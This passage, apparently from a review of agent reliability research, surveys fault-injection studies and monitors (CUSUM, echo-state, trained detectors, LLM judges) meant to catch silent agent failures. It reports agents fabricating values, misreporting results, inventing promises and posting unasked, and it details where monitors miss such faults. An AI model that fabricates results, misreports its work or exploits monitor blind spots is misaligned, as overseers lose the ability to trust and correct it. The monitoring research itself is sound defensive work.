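Many dashboards display the share of runs that complete. Iannillo and colleagues tested how faults affect that share by injecting the mix of faults they had derived from MCP bug reports, which is mostly explicit errors. They ran 25 tasks with three agent frameworks and two models (gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B) under three conditions, repeating each combination three times, for 1,350 runs. A run counted as complete if the agent returned an answer before reaching a time or step limit and without an unhandled exception.

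Depending on the framework and model, 95 to 100% of runs completed without injected faults, and 88 to 97% completed with them. But the average task-completion score, which a judge model assigned out of ten, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 (60%) when faults were injected. Among the runs that completed in both conditions, it still fell by 57%. Iannillo and colleagues found no evidence that the larger model kept more of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

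An agent can get a lower score without misleading anyone. In one run, the agent said that it could not reach the map search and offered to try another way, and the judge gave it zero on every measure. A completion metric counts both that run and every fabrication as successes, so an operator cannot use it to distinguish an admitted failure from a made-up result.

Agents also make the opposite error. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory, without calling the conversion tool, and scored 9.8 out of ten for fulfilling the task. Iannillo and colleagues call this tool bypass. They counted it in 27 of the 450 runs with faults and 21 of the 450 runs that used the same software with no faults injected, so agents mostly do this whether or not a tool is broken.

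Stricter tests of success can also miss corrupted data. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports that injected wrong values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the spread could be tracked, and that about two thirds of those episodes still passed. Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated services with the state the same model had left after a fault-free run. The two matched in 60.4% of trials with corrupted data, only slightly below the 63.3% match rate between two fault-free runs. Usually the agent had repeated the wrong value to the user without writing it anywhere. A database check would expose a flight booking that never happened, but it would miss an error that appeared only in the agent's reply.

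### Does reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their experiment without chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before acting. The share of correct answers did not change, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. It rose for all four models, and on truncated data it rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it.

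Kraishan's experiment appears to show the opposite. It paired three reasoning models, which have a separate thinking phase, with three instruct models from the same families, which do not. Across 450 matched pairs of trials, the reasoning models treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. The difference in how often they treated a faulty result as a problem was largest for Qwen3 (67.5% for the reasoning model against 84.0% for the instruct model). It was smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5 (82.0% against 88.2%) and depended on how Kraishan analysed the data. For DeepSeek, it could have been due to chance.

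The tension is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5, which appears in both studies. It fabricated more when its written reasoning was removed, yet it noticed failures less often when given a thinking phase. The studies used different baselines, however. Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. Kraishan compared a separate thinking phase with ordinary written reasoning, because the instruct models could still write text between calls and were prompted to work step by step. Both results can hold if the first written remarks help and the extra thinking adds little.

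The two studies also measured different outcomes. Kaynar and colleagues graded the final answer against the truth, whereas Kraishan's judge looked at what the agent wrote after the fault and counted an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it as not noticing. A reasoning model might notice the fault in its thinking phase and change course without mentioning it, which would fit its more frequent changes of plan. In that case, the reasoning models mentioned problems less often but were no less careful. A trigger that reads the agent's messages would still miss any problem the agent didn't mention. Kraishan's 9.3-point figure also pools all four faults, three of them loud, so it is weak evidence about quiet faults in particular.

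The findings are consistent with each other, but they don't show that a reasoning model is safer. DeepSeek-V4, the only model that Kaynar and colleagues describe as a reasoning model, fabricated least, but they had no instruct counterpart to compare it with. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning-enhanced models invented tools more often, which is a different failure from accepting bad data. A cleaner test would run one model with thinking on and off against faults that produce no error message, and grade both its remarks and its final answers. For now, there is a decent case for letting agents write out their reasoning, but hardly any for paying for a reasoning model to protect against bad data.

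### Which prompts help?

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful, but the results depend on exactly what the prompt asks it to do. Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction to report unavailable data and never fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% on permission denials. On truncated data it rose from 38% to 40%, because an agent that treats a partial set of invoices as complete does not apply the instruction.

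Kraishan tried instructing the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. In 480 trials with the two Claude models, the rate at which they noticed quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. According to Kraishan, an earlier study, *Tools Fail* (2024), had more success with a short disclaimer. The models in that study had to accept or reject a single output on request, but Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem while carrying out a plan, which may be why a general reminder didn't help them.

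Zhu and colleagues used a more specific prompt. It warned that tools may return unexpected data and listed what to check: whether the fields were present, whether the values were reasonable, and whether the types matched what the next step needed. It also told the agent to stop and report if no available tool could complete a required step. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded when a tool returned corrupted data once:

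| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.75% | 27.75% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.00% | 14.75% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.50% | 9.25% |

The two strongest models in the table improved a lot, and the weakest did not improve. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed well below the 71.25% it scored on tasks without faults. The corrupted data were also unusually easy to catch, because Zhu and colleagues required them to be detectable by common sense or basic logic. Such a prompt might prevent the refund error if the database reported "40 invoices" above a list of 20, but it would not help if the database returned 20 tidy rows and no count.

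Zhang and colleagues went further and added a separate step, the State Checker, in which the model had to assess whether a tool result was trustworthy before using it. All three models they tested detected more errors and went back to the source more often, and GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often as before. Task success rose much less, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it did not rise.

Even without the State Checker, models that noticed a wrong value did not always repair it. They completed the task in 65.5% of runs if they queried the source again and in 38.7% if they did not. These conditions were favourable because the source itself was sound in every case. In one run, the agent recovered the correct time window for a live-stream, used it to fetch the right comments, and then replaced it with a ten-minute window it had made up. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the contradictions an agent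 points out could still be useful to a person or another program supervising it. An escalation trigger could use them only if it read the agent's remarks as well as its error codes.

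## Can unusual behaviour be detected from an agent's trace?

Statistical monitors can detect loops, accumulated tool errors and abrupt changes of goal in an agent's trace. They miss most content errors that don't change the agent's behaviour, and operators usually have to refit them when the agent or its model changes. Unlike a retry counter, which tracks one number, a statistical monitor considers many features of a run together and compares them with earlier runs. Operators don't have to list in advance how the agent might go wrong, and the simplest monitors need only examples of successful runs.

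### From a trace to a surprise score

A monitor needs features, which are numbers that describe a run. Pathak and colleagues compute 16 for each finished run, including the total number of steps, the number of distinct steps, the tokens used and the duration. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) computes 43 for every step, so that the monitor can raise an alarm during the run.

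Dubey divides the 43 features into three channels. The meaning channel represents the text of the step as 32 numbers computed from three-character sequences, so it captures shared wording more than meaning. The uncertainty channel uses four numbers to summarise how improbable the model rated the tokens it wrote. The action channel records the type of action, how long it took, how much text it produced and whether an error occurred. A later version adds features such as the distance between the current step and the original task, which grows if the agent drifts off the subject. Because the action channel includes errors and delays, some of the anomalies the monitor detects are infrastructure faults.

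The next ingredient is a model of healthy runs, which can be as simple as an average and a standard deviation for each feature. If healthy refund runs make 5 tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of 1, a run with 9 calls lies 4 standard deviations above normal. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features at once:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of features for the new run or step, μ is the healthy average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. A run with many steps and very few tokens can be far from normal by this measure even if both counts are within their usual ranges.

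The Mahalanobis distance scores each step without regard to the steps before it. Dubey's main monitor instead predicts the features of the next step from the run so far. It uses an echo-state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed, so only the output layer needs fitting. The surprise score for a step is the squared prediction error relative to the typical error on healthy runs. Fitting takes 1.7 seconds, and scoring a step takes less than a millisecond, including computing its features.

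### Adding up small surprises

A simple trigger would fire whenever one step's surprise exceeded a limit. This works badly for agents, because a healthy run can contain one odd step, while a failing run may contain many steps that are each only slightly odd. Dubey therefore uses the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting changes in a continuing process:

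S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S_t is the running total after step t, starting at 0, and z_t is the surprise at step t, standardised so that healthy steps average 0. The rule subtracts an allowance, k, at every step so that ordinary variation does not build up. The trigger fires when S_t passes a threshold.

With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the table compares a run whose surprise stays at 1.2 with a run that has one surprise of 3 and then returns to 0.

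| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total, steady surprise of 1.2** | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| **Total, single spike of 3** | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The steady surprise triggers an alarm at step 6. The spike never does, although it is two and a half times as large.

The allowance also delays or prevents alarms when surprise is low but steady. A steady surprise of 0.6 adds only 0.1 per step and triggers an alarm at step 41, after most runs have ended, while a steady surprise of 0.5 never triggers one. Lowering k would help, but it would also let the noise in healthy runs accumulate. Slow drift can be even harder to detect in practice, because a monitor that predicts each step from the previous ones may assign low surprise to every small change. In Dubey's tests, every monitor that scored surprise step by step missed slow changes of goal.

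Dubey keeps a separate total for each channel and compares the largest with the threshold, so that a clear signal in the four uncertainty features isn't diluted by the other 39. To set the threshold, Dubey applies the monitor to healthy runs it was not fitted on, records the highest total in each, and picks the value that only 5% of those totals exceed. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on new healthy runs requires at least 19 such runs. If a new healthy run resembles n earlier ones, the chance that it has the highest total is 1/(n + 1), which falls to 5% when n is 19. The guarantee also requires new healthy runs to resemble the earlier ones, which they often don't after a change of model.

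### What 98% accuracy measures

Classifiers that use features of whole runs can reach high accuracy. Pathak and colleagues collected traces from a stock-market assistant and a smaller set from a research-and-writing assistant. XGBoost, a supervised method that learns from labelled normal and anomalous traces, classified 98% of the held-out stock-market traces correctly. SVDD, a one-class method that fits the smallest sphere around the normal traces, classified 96% correctly. On the smaller dataset, XGBoost scored 95% and SVDD 90%.

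These figures are weaker evidence about silent failures than they seem, because the labels also cover errors and repeated calls. A monitor can detect a repeated call almost directly by comparing the number of steps with the number of different steps, and both features ranked among the most important for XGBoost and SVDD. Of the 2,921 anomalous stock-market traces, 1,484 contained a repeated call and 1,245 contained an error. The overlap is unknown, so two one-line rules, one for repeated calls and one for errors, would have caught between 51% and 93% of the anomalies.

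XGBoost missed 13 of the 438 anomalies in the test set, and SVDD missed the same 13 and three more. Pathak and colleagues found that the misses tended to be short runs that left the expected path without an error or a repeated call. An operator would most want a behavioural monitor for these runs, since a simple rule can find errors and repeated calls. The labels also leave out answers with missing details, although Pathak and colleagues list them as a kind of silent failure. The half-the-rows refund would therefore count as normal, because the agent followed the usual path, called each tool once and received no error.

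The paper's total of 4,275 stock-market traces is also inconsistent with its counts of 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces, which sum to 4,725. The stated total probably has two digits swapped, because the test results fit the larger number. XGBoost's 13 misses and one false alarm would give 98.03% accuracy on about 710 traces, which is 15% of 4,725.

### Which failures a healthy baseline exposes

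Dubey's study is more informative because it reports detection separately for each kind of failure. It covers 2,823 runs, mostly with small models (Qwen2.5 at 3 and 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion) and some with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. Dubey injected failures at known steps and measured how many the echo-state monitor detected in each of nine collections of real-agent runs:

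| Injected failure | Share detected, lowest to highest collection |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Tool errors that pile up | 17–100% |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed tool result | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor is best at detecting failures that change what the agent does and worst at detecting those that change only what the agent reads. This may be because corrupted data has little effect on the length of a run, adding only about half a step in Kraishan's fault-injection experiments.

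Dubey then added nine features based on the tool results themselves, such as whether a result is relevant to the query, is validly formatted or contains odd characters. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% across 313 runs, catching 96 more runs without missing any that were caught before. For malformed results alone, it rose from 7% to 90% across 58 runs. When the new and old features shared a single false-alarm limit, overall detection of corrupted content reached only 45%, so part of the gain seems to come from allowing more false alarms. Even the best version cannot detect a wrong number in the right format. The 20 invoices in the refund example are relevant to the query and well formed, so all nine features would look normal.

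The monitor also caught problems in an agent's actions more often than problems in its content on ATBench, an external benchmark of agent runs that its makers labelled safe or unsafe. In 604 runs from the benchmark, it caught 51% of those in which the agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

Injected failures may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey ran a model 30 times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, and 11 runs failed without any injection. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it gave an answer that its sources did not support. The monitor caught one of the three made-up counts. Its AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, which is worse than guessing, presumably because a run that simply stops contains little that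 looks unusual. It also raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they are a reason not to assume that the injected results will hold for natural failures.

### Does the model's own uncertainty help?

Token uncertainty added almost nothing in Dubey's data, even though a model might assign lower probabilities to its own words when it is making something up. Removing the uncertainty channel from four collections left the AUROC unchanged to three decimal places, so operators whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities may lose little without them.

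Several studies suggest why a model's token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether its run is failing. *TRACER* (2026) notes that a model's confidence in its tokens can stay high while it repeats itself or misuses a tool. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found long, incorrect runs with low average entropy, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on a few candidate tokens. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) compared 250 successful and 250 failing runs of a coding agent. Entropy in the failing runs differed in one direction while the agent was reasoning and in the opposite direction while it was writing a tool call, so a single average over the whole step obscures the difference.

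Uncertainty is also better at revealing obvious faults than subtle ones. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to the replies it received from tools. Explicit failure messages stood out as abnormal for the tool's format, but inconsistent replies in the correct format did not.

Another approach is to ask the agent how sure it is. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models, from 27 billion to a trillion parameters, which stated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of web-research tasks and difficult exam questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, stated confidence and every measure based on token probabilities scored 0.60 or less, and 90% of the way through,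 all were still below 0.70. Combining five signals did not improve on stated confidence alone.

This appears to happen because agents often change direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web, agents changed search strategy at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in a line of search is weak evidence about the final answer if the agent is about to abandon that line. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the fourth, which combined two of the clues, led it to the man, and it finished at 95%.

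Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the agent's final confidence and restarting the run if it is low. That suits research, where a wrong answer does no harm until someone uses it. The refund agent's harness would have to ask for the confidence just before the payment call. Even then, high confidence would offer little protection in the half-the-rows run, because the agent has no reason for doubt.

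### Moving a monitor to another agent

A one-class monitor learns what is normal for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and temperature. Dubey fitted a monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The Llama failures were therefore detectable, but the original monitor flagged Llama's normal behaviour because it differed from Qwen's.

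*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem in long conversations. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini was applied unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, respectively, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that had not drifted.

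A monitor can have a usable AUROC on a new agent and still be a poor trigger. Dubey applied the echo-state monitor to 1,882 runs from AFTraj-2K, a dataset that another team built from several agent frameworks. The AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% false-alarm setting the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would catch.

Timing explains much of the gap, because 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the error and CUSUM needs several steps to build up. Only 53 of the 771 failed runs continued for at least nine steps after the error. The monitor caught about half of these, which made up about 27 of its roughly 37 detections. For a short task such as a refund, a trigger that needs to accumulate evidence will usually fire too late.

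Refitting the monitor takes almost no computing time. The work is in collecting new healthy runs and checking that they are healthy, because a monitor fitted on runs with undetected faults would treat those faults as normal.

### Monitors trained on failures

Four other teams trained more elaborate monitors, and three of those teams used examples of failure. The approaches differ mainly in what an operator must know about past runs.

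*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) has the lightest requirements. It trains a small neural network on 5,752 good plans, each paired with its task. The network learns to compress a plan into 128 numbers and rebuild it, and to place each plan near its own task and away from other tasks. A plan counts as anomalous if the network rebuilds it badly or places it far from its task. Advani used synthetic anomalies to help set the threshold, so the method isn't purely one-class.

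The network achieved an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94 on anomalies that GPT-5 had inserted into good plans. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps together reached at most 0.69, because averaging hides a single odd step. Advani also reports recall of 86% and 92% on two outside collections of real failures, but neither contains healthy runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100% on them. F1 falls from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of eleven or more, since the network has to represent every plan with 128 numbers, however long it is.

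*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on past runs, labelled only by whether each run succeeded, to recognise which partial runs tend to end in failure. A language model is used once, before training, to help decide how to extract fields from the trace. After that, the monitor makes no language model calls.

They tested it on four benchmarks, covering web browsing, customer service, command-line work and a mix of tasks. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 56% to 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. The actual false-alarm rates ranged from about 7% to 13%.

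By changing how far ahead PrefixGuard predicts, an operator can choose between catching more failures and catching them earlier. On the customer-service benchmark, predicting failure within three steps caught 99.7% of failed runs, with an average of 17% of the run remaining. Predicting failure at any later point in the run caught 88%, with 55% remaining. Detectors fitted only on successful runs did worse. DeepLog and LogBERT, two established log monitors, caught between 8 and 56% of failed runs. A third method caught every failed run on three benchmarks, but with only 4 to 8% of the run remaining.

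These early warnings are consistent with the weak mid-run results of Li and colleagues, who tested uncertainty signals rather than a monitor trained on outcomes. Every task in PrefixGuard's test set also appeared in its training data, an advantage that a new service would lack. The command-line benchmark has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, so the monitor may partly have learned which tasks agents usually fail. Huang, Hu and colleagues did not measure its performance on unseen tasks or agents. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) acknowledges that its method, which also learns from outcomes, may need refitting for a new domain or agent.

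Outcome labels are less reliable outside benchmarks. A benchmark has a program that checks every result, but a company may never learn that a customer was refunded $200 instead of $400. If it records that refund as a success, the monitor will learn to classify similar runs as successful.

TrajAD and AgentForesight need the most detailed labels, because both learn to find the step where a run went wrong. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took good runs, altered one step in each and had a language model continue from there. It then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the resulting pairs. The fine-tuned model had 83% precision and 82% recall on held-out runs and located the error correctly in 54% of cases. Without fine-tuning, the same model had 69% recall and located the error in about 6% of cases.

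Because half of the TrajAD test runs were anomalous, these figures imply that the model falsely flags about 17% of healthy runs. If only 1% of a service's runs were anomalous, about 5% of the model's alarms would be correct. TrajAD transferred well to a kind of task left out of its training, with an F1 of 83.1% against 83.8% for a version trained on that task. Reading the text may transfer better than measuring distances from a baseline. However, the same pipeline produced the errors in both the training and test sets, so this test was easier than a change of agent in a real service would be.

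*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide after every step whether to let an agent continue or raise an alarm. The model tries to catch the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. For this purpose, the team built AFTraj-2K, a dataset of about 2,300 runs. They injected some of the errors themselves and located the others by requiring several language models to agree.

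AgentForesight found the exact step where the run went wrong in 59.5% of failed runs and raised false alarms on only 2.4% of healthy ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger general model, found the step in 54% but raised false alarms on 43%. The 2.4% may be optimistic, because the team removed every healthy run with an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from its subgoal. Real agents make such slips and recover, and a monitor's false alarms are likely to occur in those runs. Results were also weaker on general agent tasks (an F1 of 49 for finding the exact step) than on mathematics (77) and coding (79).

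| Monitor | What it learns from | Cost in use | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's echo-state monitor | Healthy runs of the same agent | Under 1 ms per step | AUROC 0.885 after refitting; 4.8% of failures caught on AFTraj-2K |
| Trajectory Guard | 5,752 good plans; synthetic anomalies for the threshold | 32 ms per plan on a graphics processor | F1 of 0.88–0.94 on synthetic anomalies |
| PrefixGuard | 4,233 to 24,077 runs per benchmark, with outcomes | No language-model calls | 56–93% of failures caught at a nominal 10% false-alarm rate |
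| TrajAD | About 57,000 runs, half with a synthetic error | One call to a 4-billion-parameter model at each check | 83% precision and 82% recall on balanced data |
| AgentForesight | About 2,000 runs, with the decisive error marked | One call to a 7-billion-parameter model at every step | Exact step found in 59.5% of failures, with 2.4% false alarms |

The five monitors can't be ranked from these results because their tests used different tasks, failures and measures. Dubey's monitor and AgentForesight were both tested on AFTraj-2K, but AgentForesight had a clear advantage because it had learned from other runs in that dataset. A new service that has only healthy runs can start with a one-class monitor for loops and tool problems. It can move to outcome-based training once someone has checked the results of thousands of its runs.

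### Drift across many runs

Some changes are too small to notice in any single run but matter across thousands. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, one of which altered the default amount of reasoning. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague decline. Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it did not reproduce the problem in internal use or tests.

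Another change, added on April 16, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, broader tests later showed that the instruction had lowered quality by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

Such a decline is hard to detect. If an agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, an operator would need about 2,900 runs of each version, all with known outcomes, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. A per-run monitor would not help, because nearly every run still looks normal.

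One remedy is to give the old and new versions the same fixed set of requests. *RADE* (2026) defines drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to escalating. If 12 of 200 refund requests change, the drift is 6%. A person can then inspect those 12 requests, and some of the changes may be improvements. The statistic misses a refund that changes from $400 to $200, because the agent pays in both cases.

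The 6% should also be compared with the model's normal variation, since a model can give different results on the same request without any update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version of a model gave inconsistent results on 2.8% of requests in one case and 7.0% in another. That study used GPT models from 2023, so an operator should measure the current variation by running the old version twice on the same requests.

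*AgentAssay* (2026) compares how two versions of an agent work as well as their outcomes. It summarises each run as a short list of numbers, called a behavioural fingerprint, which covers features such as tool use and depth of reasoning. It then uses Hotelling's T² test to check whether the two versions' average fingerprints differ by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the averages, multiplied by n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The same difference therefore gives a larger statistic when there are more runs. A significant result shows that behaviour has changed, but a person or a further test is needed to determine whether it has become worse.

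A model update can raise average scores and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Sheng and Lu (2026) found this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions and did not act as agents. In one case, a newer Qwen model answered 2,925 to a school arithmetic problem that its predecessor had correctly answered with 7,425. Sheng and Lu tested signals that might predict such reversals, but none worked best across all tasks and updates.

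Operators can also apply CUSUM across runs instead of steps. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a standard change-detection problem, in which the aim is to detect a shift in almost any stream of scores quickly without too many false alarms. Suppose the refund agent's daily average payment is normally $400, with a standard deviation of $50, and a database bug begins to cut off long invoice lists. The average falls to $300, which is 2 standard deviations below normal. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the total rises by 1.5 a day and reaches 4.5 on the third day, triggering the alarm. A monitor that checked each refund separately could miss the bug indefinitely. The CUSUM alarm would still come too late for the first customers affected, and a real fall in sales would also trigger it.

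An update can also invalidate the monitor. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that comparing a new model with the old model's healthy runs produces either false alarms or false reassurance. It proposes suspending the agent after every model change until a new baseline has replaced the old one. This procedure is untested, but Dubey's 75% false-alarm rate on a different model supports the reasoning. The procedure also assumes that the operator knows about the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which the provider can point at updated versions. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. An operator who reruns the fixed requests only when the version number changes would miss such a shift, so the requests also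 have to run on a schedule.

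## Can a second model or a fixed check catch what statistics miss?

An LLM judge and a deterministic check both examine the content of a run, which statistical monitors mostly ignore. A judge can respond to anything written in the trace, but in tests judges have missed many failures and flagged many good runs. A deterministic check finds only the errors its author anticipated, but it has been far more reliable on those. Neither can detect a wrong value that agrees with everything else in the trace.

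### What a judge reads, returns and costs

A judge's prompt contains an instruction and some part of the run. That part may be only the customer's request and the agent's reply, or it may also include every tool call and result and the agent's written reasoning. The judge returns a verdict, often with a confidence level, the step where the run appears to have gone wrong, and a short explanation.

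*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports that a judge call took about four seconds, while a small text classifier took 1.19 milliseconds. Judging long traces also costs money. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 275 traces from five multi-agent applications, with a median length of about 108,000 tokens. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on all of them cost $16.45, or about six cents each. Running it on condensed versions with one line per step cost $1.91, and it diagnosed faults about equally well.

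One team injected a known fault into most of its runs and asked five models to name the fault from condensed traces. The models put the right fault among their top three guesses in 23 to 25 of 25 cases when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 0 to 5 of 25 when the injected fault altered a tool's output. These results may understate what a second model can do, because four of the five models were small and naming a fault is harder than flagging a run. Still, the models did best on the faults that a one-line rule on error codes would catch without a model.

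Dubey found a similar weakness when testing Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge. On 161 prompts from labelled runs, it caught 54.8% of failures and falsely flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. A simulation in the same study had assumed rates of 90% and 2%. If one run in 100 fails, 31% of flagged runs would be real failures at the assumed rates, but only about 10% at the measured rates.

The judge caught all 21 abrupt changes of goal but only 18% of the cases of corrupted context, where the injector had damaged the material the agent was working from. Dubey's statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted context on the same collection of runs, but did much worse on corrupted content elsewhere.

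### What the judge sees and what it is asked

A judge's error rates depend heavily on its prompt. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge* on a simulated support desk that issues refunds. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, each made by injecting one fault into a correct run. The main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model.

When the judge read only the request and the reply, it could not distinguish correct runs from copies with any of four fault types, such as a refund issued without an eligibility check. These faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text in both cases. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty copies, depending on the fault type, and flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the originals from the flag rate on the faulty copies, which gave a difference of zero here.

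When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. With only 100 correct runs, though, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, about 55% of flagged runs would be faulty.

Even this judge usually missed invented promises in the agent's reply. The injector had added one in 50 runs, for instance that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught one of the four wordings in all 8 runs that used it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, had a detection rate of 99%, but it is useless as a trigger because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

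In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), six open models judged agents that work with medical records. The judges wrongly flagged more than half of the correct runs when shown only the final answer, 39 to 44% when also shown the tool calls, and 6 to 8% when also shown the tool results. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it made the judges worse at catching misreported values. OpenTelemetry leaves tool results out of its records by default, so unless the operator changes that setting, the judge would lack the most important evidence.

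Asking the same judge more than once adds little. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three samples from one judge, which tripled the time per trace from 10 to 30 seconds without a measurable gain. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations and had a judge assess each one twice. The two verdicts matched in 98.2% of cases, but they agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database in only 56.2%.

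### Judges on ordinary failures

Real failures are less clear-cut than injected ones. When Mohammadi had the 14B model operate the support desk itself in 60 runs, fixed rules found 13 bad runs. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13 and 4 of the other 47.

The largest test on natural failures used stronger models. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,423 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. Six judges decided whether each run contained a mistake. The table gives results for three of the judges on software repair and terminal tasks. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

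| Judge | Software: bad runs caught | Software: good runs flagged | Terminal: bad runs caught | Terminal: good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32% | 17% | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 48% | 97% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 55% | 98% | 80% |

On the terminal tasks these judges have F1 scores of 87 to 88%, only slightly above the 86% that a trigger would score by flagging every run, because three quarters of the runs were bad. The judges also gave little help in locating mistakes. None of the six found the exact first mistake in more than a third of the bad runs in either domain, although GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it about half the time.

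Newer models may catch more failures simply because they flag more runs overall. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), two GPT-6 judges each missed 1 of 60 failed runs but flagged all 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 missed 6 failed runs and flagged 3 successful ones. Ten successful runs is a very small sample, and some may have contained a mistake that the agent later repaired, so flagging them was not necessarily wrong.

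Letting the judge investigate can help more. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on good runs and on bad runs. GPT-5.5 reached 68.6% with a direct prompt and 80.9% when working inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The benefit varied between models. Claude Opus 4.7 approved a run in which the agent had posted to a company-wide channel without being asked.

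Models that check agents often seem to miss side effects of this kind. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found that one fast "decision model" judged the success of web agents about as well as GPT-5.6, with an AUROC of 0.92. But the decision models had F1 scores of only 7 to 35% at detecting side effects.

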